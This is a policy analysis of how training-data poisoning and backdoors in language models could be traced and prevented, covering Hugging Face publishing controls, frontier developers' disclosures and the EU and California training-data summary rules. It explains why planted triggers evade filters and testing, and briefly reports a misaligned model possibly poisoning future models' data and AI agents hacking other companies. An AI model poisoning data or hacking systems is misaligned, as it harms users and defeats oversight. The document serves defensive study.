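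The company already verifies some organisations' accounts, including more than 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. It could make the library warn users before they download from an unverified account. This would make impersonating a known publisher harder, but it would also cast suspicion on the individuals and small groups who do much of the work on the platform. Independent developers accounted for 39% of model downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. If the library printed a warning for all of them, most users would learn to ignore it. A verified publisher can also release poisoned data unknowingly, as anyone who builds on Common Crawl might.

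As a narrower change, Hugging Face could permanently retire any account name that once hosted a popular dataset, which would inconvenience hardly anyone. Zhao and colleagues describe an attack in which someone registers a dataset name that a respected organisation has abandoned, then collects downloads from people who still trust the name. This works like the expired-domain attack, except that one company controls all the names.

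Making provenance visible would require more work from publishers. Hugging Face's recommended template for dataset descriptions already has a section on it. In 2023 fewer than a third of datasets had any description, but those that did accounted for 95% of downloads. Among datasets with descriptions, 86% of the 100 most downloaded had every main section of the template filled in, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. Making provenance compulsory for popular datasets would therefore add little work for most of their publishers. Requiring it for all datasets would mostly produce hasty or invented answers, and might send some uploaders to rival platforms such as Google's Kaggle, which hosted about twice as many datasets as Hugging Face in July 2024.

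Free text is also hard to use. A corpus maker with a list of suspect web pages needs to know which Common Crawl releases a dataset drew on, when its maker collected the data, and which other datasets went into it. Separate fields for these facts would let a program find every dataset that might contain a given page. Somebody would have to check the entries, at least for the most popular datasets. If each dataset took one working day, checking 2,000 would take about nine people a year. The company could check a sample with much less work.

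Hugging Face could also require publishers to sign the most downloaded datasets, which would protect against anyone who steals a publisher's password as well as intruders on its own servers. Signing only works if the library verifies signatures by default and users get each publisher's public key from somewhere an intruder on Hugging Face's servers can't change it. Publishers would have to store their private keys safely, replace lost ones, and change the automated systems that upload their data. This extra work may lead a student with one popular dataset to delay the next release.

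The large publishers could manage signing, and Hugging Face could offer them benefits in return. In August 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) announced that Hugging Face was roughly tripling the institute's storage on the platform to nearly two petabytes and exempting it from the usual rate limits. Hugging Face could make such benefits conditional on signing. Ozment and Schechter recommend this kind of bundling to get a protection started. Hugging Face could sign FineWeb first, since it both publishes and hosts that dataset.

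## Frontier developers: private checks on shared data

The companies that train the largest models have far more money than Common Crawl or the Allen Institute, and a backdoor in one of their products could affect millions of people. A developer can protect its own training run, warn others about a poisoned source, or get its suppliers to check the data, either by paying for the checks or by refusing to buy unchecked data. Frontier developers clearly filter their own data, but there is little public sign that they warn others or get suppliers to run checks.

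### What developers disclose

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long but describes the training data in one paragraph. The data was a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Anthropic used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". Anthropic also says it conducts "due diligence" on the data, without explaining what that involves. That sentence sits between two about how its crawler treats websites, so it may refer to permission to use the pages rather than security. The paragraph contains nothing about poisoning, hashes or provenance records. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences in the training section of November's card.

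Anthropic reviewed some training data more closely for the September card, but it did so to study how the model behaved in training exercises, such as whether it lied or cheated to get a better score. According to Simula, a Norwegian research institute, researchers who examined the card for an earlier model, Fable 5, noted that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. Contamination usually means that test questions have leaked into the data, so the omission is not evidence of poisoning.

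OpenAI is no more specific. In the summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content that EU law requires, it describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". In its safety overview, it cites the composition of the pretraining data as one reason Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. These descriptions would fit a company that screened every document for signs of an attack as well as one that only removed spam and instructions for making weapons.

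The best comparison across companies is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores 13 companies on how much they disclose, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. Twelve concern how the company acquired its data, including its five largest public datasets and the name of its crawler. Five concern the data's properties, such as its size and mix of languages. The table converts the published percentages for five developers into points.

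| Developer and model scored | Data acquisition (of 12) | Data properties (of 5) | Change in total score since 2024 | Other disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 3 | 0 | −5 | Later cards mention deduplication and classification |
| OpenAI, o3 | 1 | 0 | −14 | Later summary mentions filtering "for quality and safety" |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 4 | 0 | −6 | Model card and technical report came late |
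| Meta, Llama 4 | 4 | 1 | −29 | Size of the data; no technical report |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 2 | 1 | Not scored in 2024 | Size of the data |

Google's delay drew criticism from British lawmakers because the company had publicly committed to releasing such documents, as Stanford HAI reported.

Across all 13 companies, the average was 31% for data acquisition and 15% for data properties, the lowest of any topic. Eight companies got no points for data properties. The average total score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from harder questions, since the 2025 edition replaced many indicators and raised the standard for others. But companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

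None of the 100 indicators covers whether a company looks for poisoned data, so a developer could get every point for data without mentioning poisoning, or get none despite excellent private defences. The scores are still relevant because outsiders who don't know which datasets a model was trained on can't tell whether a poisoned one affected it.

IBM got all 34 points for the resources behind its model, including those for data, so a company can disclose this much and stay in business. But IBM's position is easier than OpenAI's because its scored model is small and its customers are mostly businesses, which may ask where the data came from. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses averaged about five times as many points for these resources as the other nine.

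### Why a developer keeps warnings to itself

Suppose a developer discovers that someone has planted 250 poisoned documents on an abandoned gardening forum. It can remove the forum from its own data in minutes. Warning others would take up its lawyers' time, help its rivals avoid training on the same documents, and confirm that it had collected the forum's text.

Stella Biderman, who heads the non-profit research group EleutherAI, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies hide the details of pretraining for competitive reasons and because they worry about copyright. She thought the large companies could easily afford to filter out dangerous knowledge. "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it," she said.

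Wan and colleagues also cite lawsuits as a reason for secrecy, and mention that Anthropic settled a copyright suit, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion. The judge had objected to Anthropic's collection of pirated books, not to training on books as such. A careful provenance record would show where each book came from, which would help a security team trace poisoned data but would also help a plaintiff prove piracy.

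This is a weak reason to stay silent about ordinary web pages. Anthropic's crawler sends its name to every site it visits, so the forum's owner already knows that Anthropic copied the pages. A public warning would reveal this to others, but not how much weight Anthropic gave the forum or whether any of its text survived filtering. Secrecy makes more sense for licensed collections and for the exact proportions of the mix, which rivals would like to copy.

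Embarrassment may matter more. A developer that disclosed poisoned data it had found after training would be telling customers that a model they were using might have a backdoor. It would have good reason to fix the problem first, and might then see no reason to mention it.

Developers' publications fit these incentives. Anthropic helped run the experiment that planted backdoors with 250 documents, and announced the result under its own name. The announcement alerted other developers to the danger and earned Anthropic credit as a careful company, without revealing anything about its own data sources. No frontier developer is publicly known to have named a poisoned source.

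Developers that paid for upstream checks would also benefit their rivals, but the cost is too small to deter them much. IBM told the index's makers that its Granite 3 model with 8 billion parameters cost about $10 million to build, including $4 million for data processing. Common Crawl might need a month of staff time to set up published hashes, which would cost about $14,000, or 0.35% of that data budget. Frontier developers spend far more than IBM did. They probably haven't paid for the hashes because hashes would not protect them from planted text.

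### Warnings among rivals

Developers already have a confidential way to warn each other. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, announced that every member had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats and weaknesses. The announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, lists data poisoning as an example of what members may share.

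The agreement is meant for major risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and serious cyberattacks. A backdoor that made coding agents install malware would probably qualify, but planted comments that made a model prefer Boeing to Airbus probably would not.

About a year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and safety protocols. It again listed poisoning as something members may share information about, but gave no example. Perhaps nobody had found any poisoning, but the exchange is confidential, so the public might not hear of it if somebody had.

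Restricting the exchange to members solves part of the free-rider problem. Suppose six members each find two poisoned sources a year. A member that reports both of its finds learns of ten others in return, while companies outside the group learn nothing. Each member therefore has a selfish reason to take part, provided the others do too and their finds are relevant to its data.

But the same restriction keeps the warning from those who could remove the poison for everyone. Common Crawl could flag the page, the Allen Institute could drop it from the next Dolma, and Hugging Face could recall a dataset that contained it. The Forum planned to try sharing with outsiders, starting with other frontier AI companies. Including Common Crawl and the corpus makers would do more good. They would need only the page's address and a short reason, which the Forum could pass on without revealing which member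 found the page.

Before the agreement, the Forum had already arranged for other companies' researchers to receive early notice of jailbreaks that Anthropic was about to publish. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (2026) wrote that companies need clearer frameworks and legal protections before they will share more, and pointed to cybersecurity, where the exchange of threat information is more mature.

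The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project at the standards body OASIS Open, publishes advice for anyone who builds or uses AI systems. Its *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) recommends provenance tracking for data. In a later article, the Coalition told organisations to start with data provenance and model signing.

In November 2025 the coalition released a plan for introducing such signatures in stages, described in OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025). A company would first sign its finished models, then chain signatures to record what each model was built from, and finally add statements that can be checked against a security policy. The first stage does nothing about poisoned data, but the second would help with recalls if the chain included datasets. If Hugging Face withdrew a version of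 a corpus, a developer could look up which of its models had used that version.

The coalition released a guide to incident response at the same time, and it covers data poisoning. All of this is advice, and there is no public sign that any frontier developer now refuses unsigned data because of it.

### What large buyers could demand

Developers could require more from the companies that sell them data. Anthropic's contracts with the platforms that supply human raters already include standards for the workers' wellbeing. The same contracts could require a hash of each file, the date when the vendor collected each item, and a signature over the whole list. Anthropic's software could then check every delivery and reject any that failed.

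A developer can get a vendor to adopt a cheap check without partners. In an invented example, a vendor makes $2 million a year in profit, and each of five developers accounts for 12% of it, or $240,000. If hashes and signatures cost the vendor $20,000 a year, the threat of losing one of these customers is enough to make it provide them. Screening all its data for planted text would cost $600,000, so the vendor would rather lose one customer than agree to that. But if all five insisted, it would stand to lose $1.2 million and would have reason to agree. Joint demands therefore matter most for expensive checks on content, which are also the ones that could catch poison.

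Even for hashes, a shared format would help. A vendor could prepare one list for all its customers instead of five different ones, and each developer could use the same free program to check it.

Developers don't buy from public archives, but OpenAI and Anthropic have donated to Common Crawl. Common Crawl has already said it wanted to publish signed hashes, so a donor could fund that work with a dedicated grant and would need no control over the archive. The $14,000 of staff time is about 6% of what either company gave in 2023.

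Competition law would limit how closely the buyers could coordinate. It generally allows rivals to agree on a technical standard, but subjects an agreement to stop buying from anyone who doesn't meet it to more scrutiny, since large buyers could use such a boycott to force down prices or drive out small suppliers. The Forum writes that its arrangements for sharing threat information comply with antitrust law, but that does not settle whether its members could set purchasing terms together. It would be legally safer to publish the standard and let each developer decide alone whether to require it. But then any developer could make an exception when a vendor offered useful data without hashes, and vendors would soon learn that the requirement was negotiable.

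Governments could remove much of this difficulty by imposing the requirement themselves. In an early statement on securing frontier models, Anthropic suggested that security practices could start as voluntary and later become compulsory through regulation or government purchasing. The statement was about protecting AI systems in general, but an agency buying a model could also ask for data records.

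Supplier contracts would also miss much of the data, because a developer has no vendor to hold responsible for pages it crawls itself or text its own models generate. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considers whether a misaligned model might poison the training data of future models. Protection against that has to come from controls inside the company. Anthropic has proposed one such control, "two-party control", which would stop any one person from acting alone to change systems used in training.

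A vendor could also sell the data the group rejected to developers outside it, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which release models that anyone can download and build on. A poisoned dataset might then reach many users through those models. If the group paid for better public archives instead, outside developers would benefit for free. That might annoy the companies paying, but it would protect more people than a private arrangement.

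### Whether private filtering is enough

The developers could reply that upstream checks are unnecessary. They have better classifiers than any corpus maker, they alone see the full mix of their data, and they test the finished model. There is good evidence that filtering can work. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that when text about dual-use biology, which could help people make weapons, was removed before training, the models kept their general abilities and still lacked the dangerous knowledge after up to 10,000 steps of further training designed to restore it. Fortune reported that OpenAI also filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data for an open-weight model it released in 2025.

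However, a topic filter is designed to find text on a known subject. Text about growing a pathogen has recognisable vocabulary, but a poisoned document can be about any subject, such as pear trees or aircraft. The experiment in *Deep Ignorance* did not involve planted triggers.

Testing the finished model has a similar weakness. A trigger made of eight lowercase letters and digits has 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, possible values. A developer that tried a billion a day would need almost eight years to test them all, and an attacker could use a longer string. Testers have better methods than guessing, but Anthropic wrote that it expects backdoors from intentional data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch" (quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*).

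OpenAI is similarly cautious about its alignment tests. In September 2026 it added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) saying that a lack of observed failures does not prove reliability across settings. This limitation applies especially to backdoors.

Developers also sometimes fail to keep out data they know about. Anthropic had a copy of Claude review its August 2026 risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the model pointed out that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. These were mistakes in handling data, not failures to recognise an attack, but similar mistakes could let a poisoned document into a training run even after a filter had identified it.

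The developers are right that upstream hashes and signatures cannot replace examining the text, and they are better equipped than anyone else to examine it. But an archive that compares captures of a page over time, or a host that recalls a bad version, would give them information that their classifiers cannot get from a single copy of the page.

Private filtering also doesn't protect others who train on the same data. The makers of the Turkish model built on FineWeb2 can't use Anthropic's classifiers or find out which pages they would have rejected. Anthropic could help them by running its classifiers on FineWeb, which is already public, and publishing a list of the documents they flagged. This wouldn't reveal Anthropic's own sources, including whether it had trained on FineWeb. A public list would show attackers some of what the classifiers catch, so Anthropic might prefer to give it to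 Hugging Face in confidence and let Hugging Face remove the documents from the next release.

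## The EU's public summaries of training content

Frontier developers voluntarily disclose little about their training data, but European Union law now requires them to publish a summary of it. This requirement, in Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies to everyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including groups that give their models away. The summary must cover all the training data, from pretraining to post-training.

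The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, wrote a standard form for providers to fill in. A researcher who found a poisoned dataset could in principle read the completed forms to learn which models might have been trained on it. Whether that works depends on how much detail the form requires and how much of it providers supply.

### What the form requires

The form is an annex to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (24 July 2025). The table lists the form's main fields alongside the answers in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before the model's European release.

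| Field | What the provider must give | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Model name, release date, languages, latest collection date, and a size range for each type of data | More than 10 trillion tokens of text; some data from as late as 6 August 2026 |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset, general description of the others | Common Crawl, with no link or release |
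| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and of what type | Ticked "Other", a box the form doesn't have |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Third-party data from "a diverse set of domains and contexts" |
| Crawled websites | Crawler's name and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, list of top domains | GPTBot; March 2013 to May 2026; kinds of site but no domain names |
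| User data | Which of the provider's services it came from | ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, plus unnamed specialised models |
| Other sources | A description | Examples of professional work made for training |
| Processing | How the provider respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content | Obeys websites' instructions to GPTBot; screening that "may include" keyword rules and hash-matching |

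A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of one type, such as text, that the provider trained on. A provider that used 10 trillion tokens of public text could therefore leave any dataset under 300 billion tokens unnamed. Most datasets for post-training are far smaller. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor were together roughly 700,000 times smaller than this threshold.

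A provider that crawls websites itself must rank the domains by how much content it took from each and list the top 10%. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Common Crawl's November release covers 34.2 million domains. A large developer whose own crawl was equally broad would have to list 3.4 million domains and could omit the other 30.8 million, which would include most small blogs and abandoned forums.

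Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that companies didn't know whether to rank domains separately for each type of content or all together. If a company ranks them all together by file size, video sites could push text-only sites off the list.

The size ranges are so wide that readers learn little from them. The highest range for text covers anything over 10 trillion tokens. Maynard compared 11 summaries and found that Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with only three billion parameters were all in that range.

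### A form written for copyright holders

Under the Act, the summaries are meant to help people with legitimate interests, especially copyright holders, enforce their rights. The European Commission also mentions privacy, consumer protection, discrimination and competition. It hopes researchers will use the summaries to study risks and harms from the data, which is the listed aim closest to security.

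This explains many of the gaps. A newspaper mainly wants to know whether a company copied its articles, and a hash of the file containing them would not help it much. The form requires almost no information about licensed data because the rightsholder signed the contract and already knows. This is a serious omission for someone tracing poisoned data, since a vendor can sell it unknowingly and nobody outside the deal would learn which models had used it.

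Trade secrets explain most of the other omissions from the summaries. Under the Act, a summary should be "generally comprehensive" but not "technically detailed", and the Commission chose not to require disclosure of the exact mix of sources. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the AI Office for adopting the think tank's categories of data but replacing the precise figures the think tank had proposed with broad ranges.

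The Commission has a good case for keeping the mix of training data confidential, because rivals would like to copy it, but a much weaker one for the name of a Common Crawl release, which anyone can download.

### Deadlines, fines and the first requests

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If they cannot recover some of the information without disproportionate effort, they may leave it out and explain why. Some older models may therefore never have a complete summary.

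The AI Office could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above 500 million euros. The EU has since postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but did not change these dates.

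The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules and contacted developers that had not published a summary. A company that ignores repeated requests can be fined for that alone. There is no public record of a fine so far. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, described criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

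The threat of fines seems to have had some effect. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries, one of which Microsoft may not have meant as a summary, and none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. By 7 August, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had counted 39 (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had reached 80 by early December.

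Companies also released new models in those months, so enforcement doesn't explain the whole increase. The Lab's count of models without a required summary rose too, from 20 to 46. But several Chinese companies that had no published summaries in August, including DeepSeek and ByteDance, had published at least one by December.

### What the published summaries reveal

Other companies' summaries resemble OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 names Common Crawl and adds "specialized datasets" from platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, which alone hosts more than half a million datasets. Google (2026) filled in the field for Gemini 3 Pro's crawl dates with a "knowledge cut-off" of January 2025. That is the date when the model's information ends, so the field doesn't show when the crawl began.

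xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) describes private data in almost the same words as OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, down to the "diverse set of domains and contexts". It is hard to believe that two rival companies bought such similar data. More likely, their lawyers settled on the same safe sentence.

OpenAI's crawl dates begin in March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, so some of those pages must come from someone else's crawl. Ready-made public crawls belong in a different section of the form. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI bought an older crawl, put Common Crawl's dates in the wrong section, or meant something else.

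In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that most providers named Common Crawl without saying which release they had used. None of the providers listed the websites they had crawled themselves, although the form requires the top domains. The summaries were also hard to find, and the Lab's staff came across some only by accident.

The Lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra's summary got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's got a C and a D+. The best grades went to small open projects, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, whose Apertus models got an A and an A+. These projects have less to hide, and openness is part of what they offer.

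The grades measure how well a provider filled in the form, not how easily someone could trace its data. Bria AI got an A for usefulness after stating that it trained only on licensed data, and the form requires very little information about licensed data. At the other extreme, Blankvoort and colleagues reported that when asked whether it had trained Phi-4 on public data, Microsoft replied that it "follows all relevant laws" on personal information.

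### Tracing a poisoned release

Suppose a researcher discovers 250 poisoned pages in Common Crawl's release for December 2025 and wants to know which models trained on them.

The dates in the summaries can show that some models were probably not exposed to the pages, but they can't show that any model is affected. Gemini 3 Pro's data ends in January 2025, so the pages probably never reached it, though Google adds that it may update models after the cut-off. OpenAI collected some of the data for GPT-6 Astra as late as August 2026, but it may have used the December release or only older ones. The Allen Institute drew on 104 releases for Dolma 3, and the name "Common Crawl" could refer to any combination of them. OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 have the same sentence about Common Crawl as the one for GPT-6 Astra, so nobody could use them to find out whether the data had changed between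 models.

A list of releases would answer most of this. The researcher could rule out every model that hadn't used the December release and warn the developers of the rest. The list would not prove that those models had learned from the poison, because the developers' filters may have removed it. If the poison was in comments and a developer's pipeline worked like Dolma 3's, only about 10 of the 250 would get through, based on survival rates estimated by Graf and colleagues. Only the developer could search its data to find out, but the warning would let it know that it needed to.

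Now suppose the poison is on an abandoned gardening forum that a developer's own crawler visited. OpenAI's summary mentions "community and general-interest sites", which might include the forum. A complete list of the top 10% of domains would probably leave out the forum because it has so little text. If an attacker had controlled the forum only from February to June 2025, the researcher would also need the date of the crawler's visit, but OpenAI gives a period of 13 years.

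The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a domain that isn't on their list. The forum's owner could ask OpenAI whether it scraped the forum. But the arrangement is voluntary and is meant for rightsholders, so a security researcher with a list of 500 suspicious domains might get no reply.

A poisoned dataset on Hugging Face would be even harder to trace. Under the 3% rule, the developer would not have to name a small fine-tuning dataset. If the dataset was large enough that the developer had to name it, the researcher would also need its version ID or a hash to know whether the developer downloaded it before or after the publisher removed the poison. Common Crawl does not edit its files after release, so the researcher would nearly always need only the name of the release.

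The synthetic data field is the most helpful for this purpose. OpenAI names three earlier models whose output it used to train GPT-6 Astra. If someone found a backdoor in GPT-5.5, anyone could see that GPT-6 Astra had trained on that model's output and might need testing too. Clarke and colleagues found that hidden traits can pass between models through such output.

### The Act's rules on security

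Other parts of the Act deal with attacks more directly. Article 15 explicitly covers data poisoning in high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Where appropriate, providers of these systems must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of the training data or of pre-trained components.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Dutton (2026), in *The EU AI Act deadline has moved, but data lineage can’t wait*, urged companies not to put off recording where their data comes from.

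Even once Article 15 applies, it will put the duty on companies that may be unable to fulfil it. A small firm that builds a recruitment tool on GPT-6 Astra cannot inspect OpenAI's training data. The Act entitles the firm to some documentation from OpenAI, including the type and origin of the data, but the firm will mostly have to test the tool and hope its tests catch any trigger. Article 15 could still put pressure on developers if enough such firms demanded better records before buying.

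Article 55 applies to the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. Their developers must assess and reduce those risks and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that officials' first security questions were mainly about how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office was also looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies, and that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied. There is no public sign that the office has asked anyone about poisoned data.

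The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter lists checking training data for signs of tampering as one of the protections against insiders. Such checks could catch an employee who alters a file, but not a comment planted on the web. OpenAI has signed the Code. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it did not sign the one on transparency.

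The Act also requires most providers to keep technical documentation that the AI Office can demand. This documentation covers where the data came from, how the provider selected it, and how they checked for unsuitable sources. The office could therefore run the tracing test itself. After a report of poison in a Common Crawl release, the office could ask all large developers whether they had used that release, as it has already asked more than 30 companies about copyright. The answers would be confidential, which would remove most of the objection about trade secrets. Makers of free, open-source models don't have to keep this documentation unless their models pose systemic risk, but they tend to publish more about their data.

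### Should integrity rules build on the summaries?

The best reason to build on the summaries is that the hardest political work is done. The law already covers open and closed models from any country if they are on sale or available in the EU, and violations can bring large fines. The Commission can revise the form without changing the Act, and has said it will review the form where necessary as it gains experience. Security researchers would also have allies among copyright holders. The AI Accountability Lab wants providers to name the Common Crawl releases they used, because otherwise nobody can work out which web pages a model trained on.

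Others could fairly call the summaries a distraction. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that such policies often fall short of their aims, and compare them to nutrition labels designed with too little regard for research on what makes labels work. A company can name every dataset it used and still train on poisoned data, because filling in the form doesn't involve examining the data. Customers may assume the data has been checked for poison, as they might when they see a clean malware badge on Hugging Face. The AI Office also spends scarce staff time chasing missing forms.

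On poisoning, the sceptics are right about the current form. It gives companies no reason to look for planted text, and the tracing test fails at almost every step. But better summaries could support recalls, because the public has no other way to learn which closed models were trained on a withdrawn dataset.

More disclosure could also help attackers, because a complete list of the websites a developer crawls most would show them where to plant text. Naming past releases of Common Crawl carries much less risk, because nobody can add a page to a release after it is published.

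The smallest useful change is therefore to add a line to the field for large public datasets where developers identify each version they used of any dataset published in versions. For Common Crawl this would be the release name, and for a Hugging Face dataset the version ID. Developers should already know which files they downloaded, and a list of 100 releases would fit on a page. Rivals would learn how old some of the data is, but not how the developer filtered or mixed it.

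The AI Office may not need to change the form. The instructions already give "snapshots of common crawl" as an example of a public dataset, and require a name or identifier for each large one. A developer that used 100 releases of similar size could argue that each is only 1% of its data, below the 3% threshold. But the instructions forbid splitting a dataset to avoid reporting it, so the AI Office could reject that argument with a sentence of guidance.

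This would still leave out the small datasets used in post-training. The Commission would have to drop the 3% threshold to include them, and developers would probably oppose that change much more strongly, because their choice of those datasets is closer to a real trade secret.

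## California's training-data transparency law

California also requires developers to publish a description of their training data, but the law sets no standard form for it and specifies no fine. Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) became law in September 2024 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 that Californians can use, whether free or paid. Developers must post the description on their own websites before each new release or substantial update.

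The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) defines a developer as any person, company, or state or local agency that builds a generative system for the public or substantially modifies one. It sets no minimum size and makes no exception for open models. A student who fine-tunes a public model until it behaves noticeably differently, then puts it online, has the same duty as OpenAI. The law exempts systems used only for security and integrity, those used only to operate aircraft in the national airspace, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

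The law doesn't cover most of the organizations that shared training data passes through. Common Crawl has no duty under it because Common Crawl doesn't release a generative system. The Allen Institute has to describe the data behind its Olmo models, but Hugging Face doesn't have to describe the half a million datasets it hosts.

### Twelve things to describe

The table lists the law's twelve categories, how useful each could be against poisoned data, and what OpenAI wrote in its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*.

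| What the developer must describe | Use against poisoned data | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | High: could show whether a model used a poisoned source | Public data, partners' data, and data from users, trainers and researchers |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | None | Helps systems understand "human language and the world" |
| Number of data points, in ranges if need be | Little | "Trillions of tokens" |
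| Types of data points | Little | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Copyright, trademark and patent status | None | Some "may be protected by copyright" |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Some: points to a vendor | Gets some data through partnerships |
| Personal information | None | May include some |
| Aggregate consumer information | None | May include some |
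| Cleaning and processing, and its purpose | High: could reveal a search for planted text | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy |
| When the data was collected | High: could rule out exposure | From about 2018 until now |
| When the developer first used the data | Some: could show that use began before an attack | 2021 |
| Use of synthetic data | Some: hidden traits can pass between models | Yes, with no models named |

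A developer could in good faith address all twelve items the law requires without giving a dataset's hash or version number, or saying whether it had checked the data for poisoning.

Shen and colleagues traced the bill's history and found that it first required "a description" of the training data. Industry groups objected that this might be technically infeasible and would expose trade secrets, so a committee weakened the wording to "a high-level summary". The Senate later allowed developers to give the number of data points as a range. Supporters wanted to help consumers choose products and hoped the law would reduce bias and protect privacy and copyright.

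### Who can enforce it

The law sets no penalty and puts no agency in charge of enforcement. The state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, under which the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosure rule. There is no public sign that the department has taken a developer to court over it.

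It is unclear what would count as one violation. If a developer left out all twelve categories for ten models, and a court counted each omission separately, the penalty would be 12 × 10 × $2,500, or $300,000. The EU's maximum fine for a missing summary is at least 15 million euros.

Private lawsuits are unlikely to add much pressure. Shen and colleagues explain that someone suing under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money because of the missing disclosure, and can obtain only restitution or an order to comply. A firm whose coding agent had a backdoor would therefore have to show that the missing disclosure caused its losses, when the obvious cause was the backdoor.

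### What the companies posted

OpenAI's summary is under 300 words, covers all its systems together, and names no datasets. The date range doesn't help either, because "approximately 2018" to the present would include almost any attack a researcher might discover. The range also seems inconsistent with the crawl dates in the EU summary for GPT-6 Astra, which go back to 2013.

OpenAI wrote that EU summary for one model and gave it a version number and a date. The California page doesn't name any model, so a reader can't tell whether the data changed between releases.

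Anthropic's document is longer and answers the categories one by one. It doesn't name any datasets either, as Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) points out, though it mentions a general-purpose web crawler. Yet both companies named Common Crawl in their EU summaries. Evidently they don't consider the name a secret, and left it out in California because nobody required them to include it.

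Johnston gives the closest reading of Anthropic's document in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* Anthropic wrote that its datasets contain "billions of tokens". Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so Anthropic's answer may be literally true but is hardly informative. Anthropic refers readers to each model's system card for the dates when it collected public data, but Johnston found no such dates in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then the newest public model. He also could not find when Anthropic first used the data.

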